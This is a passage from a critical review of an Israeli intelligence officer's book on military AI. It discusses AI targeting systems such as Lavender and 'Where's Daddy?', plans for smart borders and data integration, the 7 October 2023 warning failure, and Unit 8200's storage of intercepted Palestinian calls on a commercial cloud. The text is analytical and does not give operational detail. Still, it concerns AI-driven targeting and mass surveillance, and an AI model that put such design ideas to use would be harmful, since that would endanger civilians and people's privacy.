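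A third system, "Where's Daddy?", bears directly on the promise to civilians. It followed people on Lavender's list and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families, The Conversation reported. Abraham told Democracy Now! that entire families had died in their houses because of these systems and an "extremely permissive" bombing policy. If the testimony is right, the army had the current information on people's locations that the book recommends, and used it to find people at home. Better software would not have prevented this, because commanders decided how high a score was enough, how long a check should take and how many bystanders a strike could kill.

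### Did the army build the book's machine?

Abraham quotes the book on the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, then reports that a machine of this kind exists. That machine closely resembles the one in the book. The suspicious signs the book lists, such as shared WhatsApp groups and frequent new phones, would suit a program that scores people.

However, the book's machine looks for rocket launchers, which makes it more like the Gospel than Lavender. In chapter 7, Y.S. writes that an army looking for targets should start with a place and then consider the people there, and start with a person only when searching for terrorists. Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" start with a person and then find the place, so they apply his method for stopping lone attackers to a bombing campaign. The Conversation puts the output of Israel's AI at 100 bombing targets a day, a fifteenth of what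 Y.S. imagined.

GRIP (2025), a Belgian research institute that studies peace and security, calls the book central to how the Israeli military thought about adopting AI. This claim about the book's influence on military thinking is plausible given the author's rank. The Guardian also reported that his unit developed Lavender.

None of this shows that engineers worked from the book, and the dates suggest they did not, at least for the Gospel. The military was already using that system in the Gaza war of May 2021, the month the book came out. Y.S. may have been describing work that colleagues had already begun. He cites a 2014 article on bringing intelligence to troops in the field, co-written by Aviv Kochavi, a former head of military intelligence. Kochavi became chief of staff in 2019, and GRIP describes the book as following the army's Momentum programme, a plan under him to create a "smart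 war machine". The book and the systems could easily resemble each other because they came from the same circle of officers.

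## FAST: the plan for rebuilding security organisations around AI

The targets machine, the search for lone attackers and the smart border all depend on data that machines can access. In chapter 4 Y.S. argues that security services lack such data because of how they are organised. Better algorithms would not help much, and enemies can buy them on the open market.

### What holds security services back

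In an example from chapter 3, Y.S. wants an analyst to be able to search for someone who spoke to a person in Iran, lives 100 metres from a suspicious place, drove north in the past hour and did not sleep at home last night. The first clue comes from intercepted calls, and the others might come from maps, cameras and phone locations. If four units hold this data on four networks, nobody can run the search. Y.S. is right that the data needs to be joined up, but he exaggerates when he adds that data which is 80% joined up may be worthless without the other 20%. An analyst without the camera data would still get a list, only a longer one.

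Y.S. gives several reasons why the data stays apart. Armies, navies, air forces and intelligence agencies each run their own network because it guarantees their independence. They keep secrets on private servers, which lack the capacity and tools of a commercial cloud. Intelligence units also have a "monopoly on the data". For years they withheld raw material from fighting units, and even from their own researchers, for fear that someone would misuse it and expose a source.

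Services also learn mainly from crises, and bad data contributes to many failures without being the obvious cause of any, so money goes to more urgent needs. Finally, services prefer technology they build themselves. Y.S. estimates that they get about 20% of their products from outside and says the share should be 80% for digital technology, but he gives no source for either figure.

Y.S.'s case against the monopoly on intelligence gives too little weight to the danger of leaks. He compares intelligence to medical information, which anyone can look up online, but a leaked intelligence report can get an informant killed. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a junior American airman who maintained computer systems, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine in an online chat group. He could do so because he had access to far more than his job required. Y.S. insists that units must still protect secrets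 when they share them, but says little about how.

Y.S.'s main technical answer is the closed-open-closed network. It keeps outsiders away from secret data, opens to bring in material from the internet, and closes again once that material is merged with the secret data. For example, an officer could photograph something with a private smartphone, send the picture to the secret network and compare it with classified files. Y.S. calls this the most complex of his challenges but never explains how to build the network.

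Bringing data in is the easier part, because a one-way link can copy internet pages into a secret network without letting anything out. The author dismisses copying as a partial solution, but searching the live internet can reveal which address or person the service is interested in. Private phones add another risk, as he found when a private Google account revealed his name. Merged data is also secret, so the more a service merges, the fewer people it can show the result to, which works against his wish to end the monopoly.

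### The three parts of FAST

FAST is the scheme in chapter 5 for getting past these obstacles:

- Foundations are the things every AI project needs: a constant campaign to collect more and more varied data, cloud technology to store and label it, a closed-open-closed network, and enough computing power.
- Acceleration means choosing a few existing strengths, such as cyber operations or border security, and improving them quickly with AI. It also covers automating analysts' tasks, weapons and vehicles, and forming small units of soldiers and robots.
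- Singularity Time means setting up laboratories and units to work on ideas that seem unrealistic today, including general AI. Y.S. doubts that a self-aware robot will ever exist, but he wants somebody to prepare for a machine that attacks a target "for its own reasons".

Y.S. considers foundations most important, and writes that if an organisation can invest in only one thing, it should be the structure of its data. He is less clear about the order of work. In chapter 5 he writes that nothing else can begin until the data system is built, but in chapter 3 he warns that organising data never ends and that an army must build every "floor" at once. The advice in chapter 3 is better, because a small project shows which data people need, while an agency that organises everything first may spend ten years on files nobody opens.

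Y.S. uses three countries to illustrate the scheme. China represents Foundations because it treats data as its most important asset and faces lower barriers to collecting it, which helps it build huge databases. Russia represents Acceleration because it concentrates on selected capabilities such as propaganda, electronic warfare and robotics. It aimed to make 30% of its military equipment robotic by 2025. Drones are now widespread at the front in Ukraine, but Russian tanks still have crews. The United States shows how the state, universities and industry can strengthen one another, often through small bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which brings in professors for about four years to run projects.

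These are sketches of government plans from 2017 to 2019, so they show what the three states intended but not whether the plans worked.

### The plan of action

The "Top 5" projects in chapter 8 put FAST into practice. Y.S. proposes data centres, faster automation, joint operations and an "Innovation System+", which would tie the big data companies to the state as closely as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are tied to it now. He also wants new units. Every security body would get a data department, every intelligence section a data officer, and every AI mission a small team with "one foot" in government and the other in industry or a university. He argues that creating new units would let an army change while its old units stay ready for a war that could start tomorrow.

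In Chapter 7, Y.S. adapts Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and says that each organisation should try to double its automated functions every year. A unit that had automated 5% of its functions would reach 80% after four years and could not double again. He calls the law a metaphor, but a manager could easily treat the yearly doubling as a quota.

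The "4 x 4" method in chapter 9 involves a weekly review of goals for the next four days, weeks, months and years. It guards against grand presentations that lead to nothing and small improvements that never add up. Y.S. says his own organisation used it and that it "appears to be a winning method", but he describes no result.

At the weekly meeting, people check whether they have done what they planned, but nobody has the job of arguing that the plan is wrong. Israeli military intelligence has had a team for that purpose since it failed to foresee the 1973 war. The team is called *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". The book never mentions this team, although it is the closest equivalent in Y.S.'s own profession to the partner with 24 objections.

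### The smart border and 7 October 2023

Y.S. would begin with one stretch of border and build the system in five steps:

1. Gather all the data on the area, including its history, its geography and the faces that often appear there.
2. Install sensors, such as cameras, drones and devices that register mobile phones.
3. Build a system that connects the different kinds of data.
4. Train a machine to notice anything unusual.
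5. Set up a standing group of analysts who work with the machine and improve it every day.

The closest real case to the border Y.S. imagined is the barrier that Israel finished along its 65-kilometre border with Gaza in December 2021. It cost about $1.1 billion and had a six-metre fence, an underground wall against tunnels, radar, cameras and remotely operated guns. Work on it began before he wrote the book, and there is no sign that its builders followed his design.

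On 7 October 2023 fighters led by Hamas broke through the Gaza border fence in dozens of places, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. They used small drones to bomb observation posts and remote guns, then cut or bulldozed the fence. In his plan for a smart border, Y.S. expects an enemy to confuse the machine, but he doesn't consider what the analysts should do when an attack like this makes their screens go dark, or how many soldiers must be close enough to respond to an alarm.

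The failure of warning damages his theory more, because people had noticed many warning signs. For months, the soldiers who watched the camera feeds, most of them young women, had reported unusual training near the fence. The New York Times revealed in November 2023 that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack. In July 2023 an experienced analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise matched the plan, but a colonel responsible for the Gaza border dismissed the scenario as imaginary. On the night before the attack, dozens of phones in Gaza switched to Israeli SIM cards, which is almost exactly the kind of clue he wants a smart border to detect. Officers saw it but waited, because no attack had followed similar signals before.

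The events of the last hours are still in dispute. According to Israel Hayom, Ronen Bar, who headed the Shin Bet security service at the time, says an alert went out at 3:03 a.m., and he has sued the prime minister for defamation.

The army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that commanders had long believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a large war. They had prepared for raids at a few points on the border. In his resignation letter, Sariel had also pointed to mistaken assumptions, although he took full responsibility for Unit 8200's part (Bohbot, 2024, *Unit 8200 commander resigns*).

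The unit did have the information, which is a reasonable defence of the sensors and collectors but does little to support the book. In chapter 3 Y.S. writes that almost every question now has a possible answer somewhere in the data, and that an officer who finds none has asked the wrong question. In 2023 an analyst asked the right question and found the answer, but she could not get her superiors to believe it, and neither more data nor a faster machine would have fixed that.

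Another line in his letter contradicts the book more directly. Sariel regretted that the unit "did not bring the intelligence gold" that would have revealed the hour of the attack, according to Israel Hayom. In chapter 3 he plays down that kind of intelligence, saying that superiority no longer comes from any single piece of information but from the mass of data and the ability to question it. Yet one reliable source close to Hamas's commanders might have been more useful that night than everything in the database.

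In 2024, Davies and McKernan quoted critics inside and around Unit 8200 who go further and blame its love of technology. That December, The Washington Post reported that former officers had complained that the unit promoted engineers at the expense of Arabic specialists and weakened a tradition of letting junior analysts take warnings directly to senior commanders. The New York Times had already reported that the unit stopped listening to Hamas fighters' hand-held radios about a year before the attack because it considered this a waste of effort.

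The radio decision is the strongest evidence for the critics, since a person listening to routine chatter might have noticed a change. But the belief that Hamas was deterred was common among generals and politicians who had nothing to do with AI, and Israel made a similar mistake in 1973, when computers played no part. Technology probably made the failure worse by giving people more confidence in what they already believed.

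A patient enemy can teach a machine that looks for unusual events to ignore him, just as he can teach the officers. The machine learns what is normal from the history of the area, so if fighters train beside the fence every few weeks, it will treat that training as normal.

### Secret data on a commercial cloud

Y.S. writes in chapter 4 that only companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft have clouds big enough for the data that security services now hold. He asks how a service can use such a cloud and "feel secure", and calls the CIA's decision to work with Amazon "just the first step". Amazon built the CIA a separate cloud, cut off from the public internet.

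Sariel soon had a chance to try the idea himself. In late 2021, a few months after the book came out, he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. According to *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), he won Nadella's support for a plan to give Unit 8200 a segregated area in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The unit then built a system that collects and stores recordings of millions of phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Most of the data sat on servers in Ireland and the Netherlands, according to Ynet's *IDF uses Microsoft cloud to monitor Palestinians, report says*.

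*Israel uses Microsoft to store “a million calls an hour”* (TRT World, 2025) noted that Microsoft denied knowing about the calls or advising on surveillance, though internal documents and sources pointed to close cooperation. Within days the company opened an "urgent" external inquiry, according to *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* (Davies and Abraham, 2025). In September 2025 it cut off the unit's access to some of the technology and told Israeli officials that the unit had broken its terms of service, according to the report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (2025). Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft, by its own account, still supplies other products to Israel's defence ministry.

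Y.S. worried about secrecy in commercial clouds but overlooked the possibility that the supplier could refuse service. He wanted the data companies to become like Lockheed Martin, which sells mainly to governments. Microsoft, however, has customers all over the world, employees who protest, and servers in countries with strict privacy laws. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data regulator to investigate the stored calls.

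Defenders of the cloud plan can reply that the harm to the unit was small. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out soon after the first article and planned to use Amazon instead. It also reported that Google and Amazon had promised in a 2021 contract not to restrict how Israel uses their clouds, even if the use breaks their ordinary terms. A state can therefore use a contract to stop suppliers from restricting uses they object to, which removes one of the few checks that worked for the people in the recordings.

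### Liberty and "everything about everyone"

In the introduction, Y.S. writes that companies such as Google know more about the population than Stalin ever did. He calls this a challenge to freedom and human rights that "opens the question" of how liberty relates to security. He returns to the comparison in chapter 6, where he warns that without laws and ethics, AI could undermine freedom.

But he never answers the question, and most of his advice favours collecting more data. In Chapter 3 he presents Google as the model for intelligence work because it presumes to know "everything about everyone". In Chapter 6 he recommends that the United States learn from China's data strategy, although he has just explained that China's advantage comes partly from weaker limits on data collection. He names no limit on what data a service may collect, how long the service may keep it or who may search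 it.

There is a serious case for storing everyone's calls. A security service can't know in advance who will become dangerous, and stored calls let it look up a suspect's past contacts once a first clue appears. This could save lives, especially with lone attackers, who often give no reason for suspicion until late.

The same feature makes the archive dangerous, because almost anyone's past calls contain something that a person with power over them could use. Sources said the army had used the recordings to blackmail people, detain them and justify killings afterwards, according to Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud to store 'a million calls'*. The sources are anonymous, but 43 reservists from Unit 8200 made a similar complaint in 2014. They refused to take part in operations against Palestinians, partly because, they said, the unit gathered private details about innocent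 people to pressure them into becoming informers.

Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote out the government that records them, so any real limit on the recording has to come from Israeli courts and officials, or from outsiders such as Microsoft.

### Can machines do 80% of a linguist's work?

An archive of that size needs machines to listen to it. Y.S. forecasts that within five years machines could take over more than 80% of the tasks of linguists who listen to and translate intercepted material. He predicts the same for image and video analysts. The five years, counted from the book's publication, ended in May 2026.

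No intelligence service has published figures that would show whether the forecast was right. Speech recognition and translation have improved greatly since 2019, and for clear recordings in a major language the forecast now looks reasonable, perhaps even cautious. Intercepted calls are harder because people mumble, speak in dialect and use code words. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that a machine had confused an Arabic word for part of a grenade launcher with the identical word for "payment", and that the person checking the translation had at first missed the mistake. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 has since worked on a language model trained on intercepted Arabic, because commercial models handled spoken dialects badly.

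The percentage also depends on what counts as the work. If the unit really stored a million calls an hour and each lasted two minutes, it would need more than 33,000 people listening at all times. Machines must do nearly all of that listening, but they have not replaced anyone, because linguists never did it. They also create new work for people who can tell whether a flagged call is a threat or harmless.

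The army seems to have drawn that conclusion. In July 2025 Israeli newspapers reported that military intelligence would teach all its staff about Islam and half of them Arabic. Y.S. said that human analysts would become more important, but his plan sets targets only for replacing their work. A better target would come from regularly having experienced linguists listen to a random sample of calls the machine has marked harmless and count what it missed.
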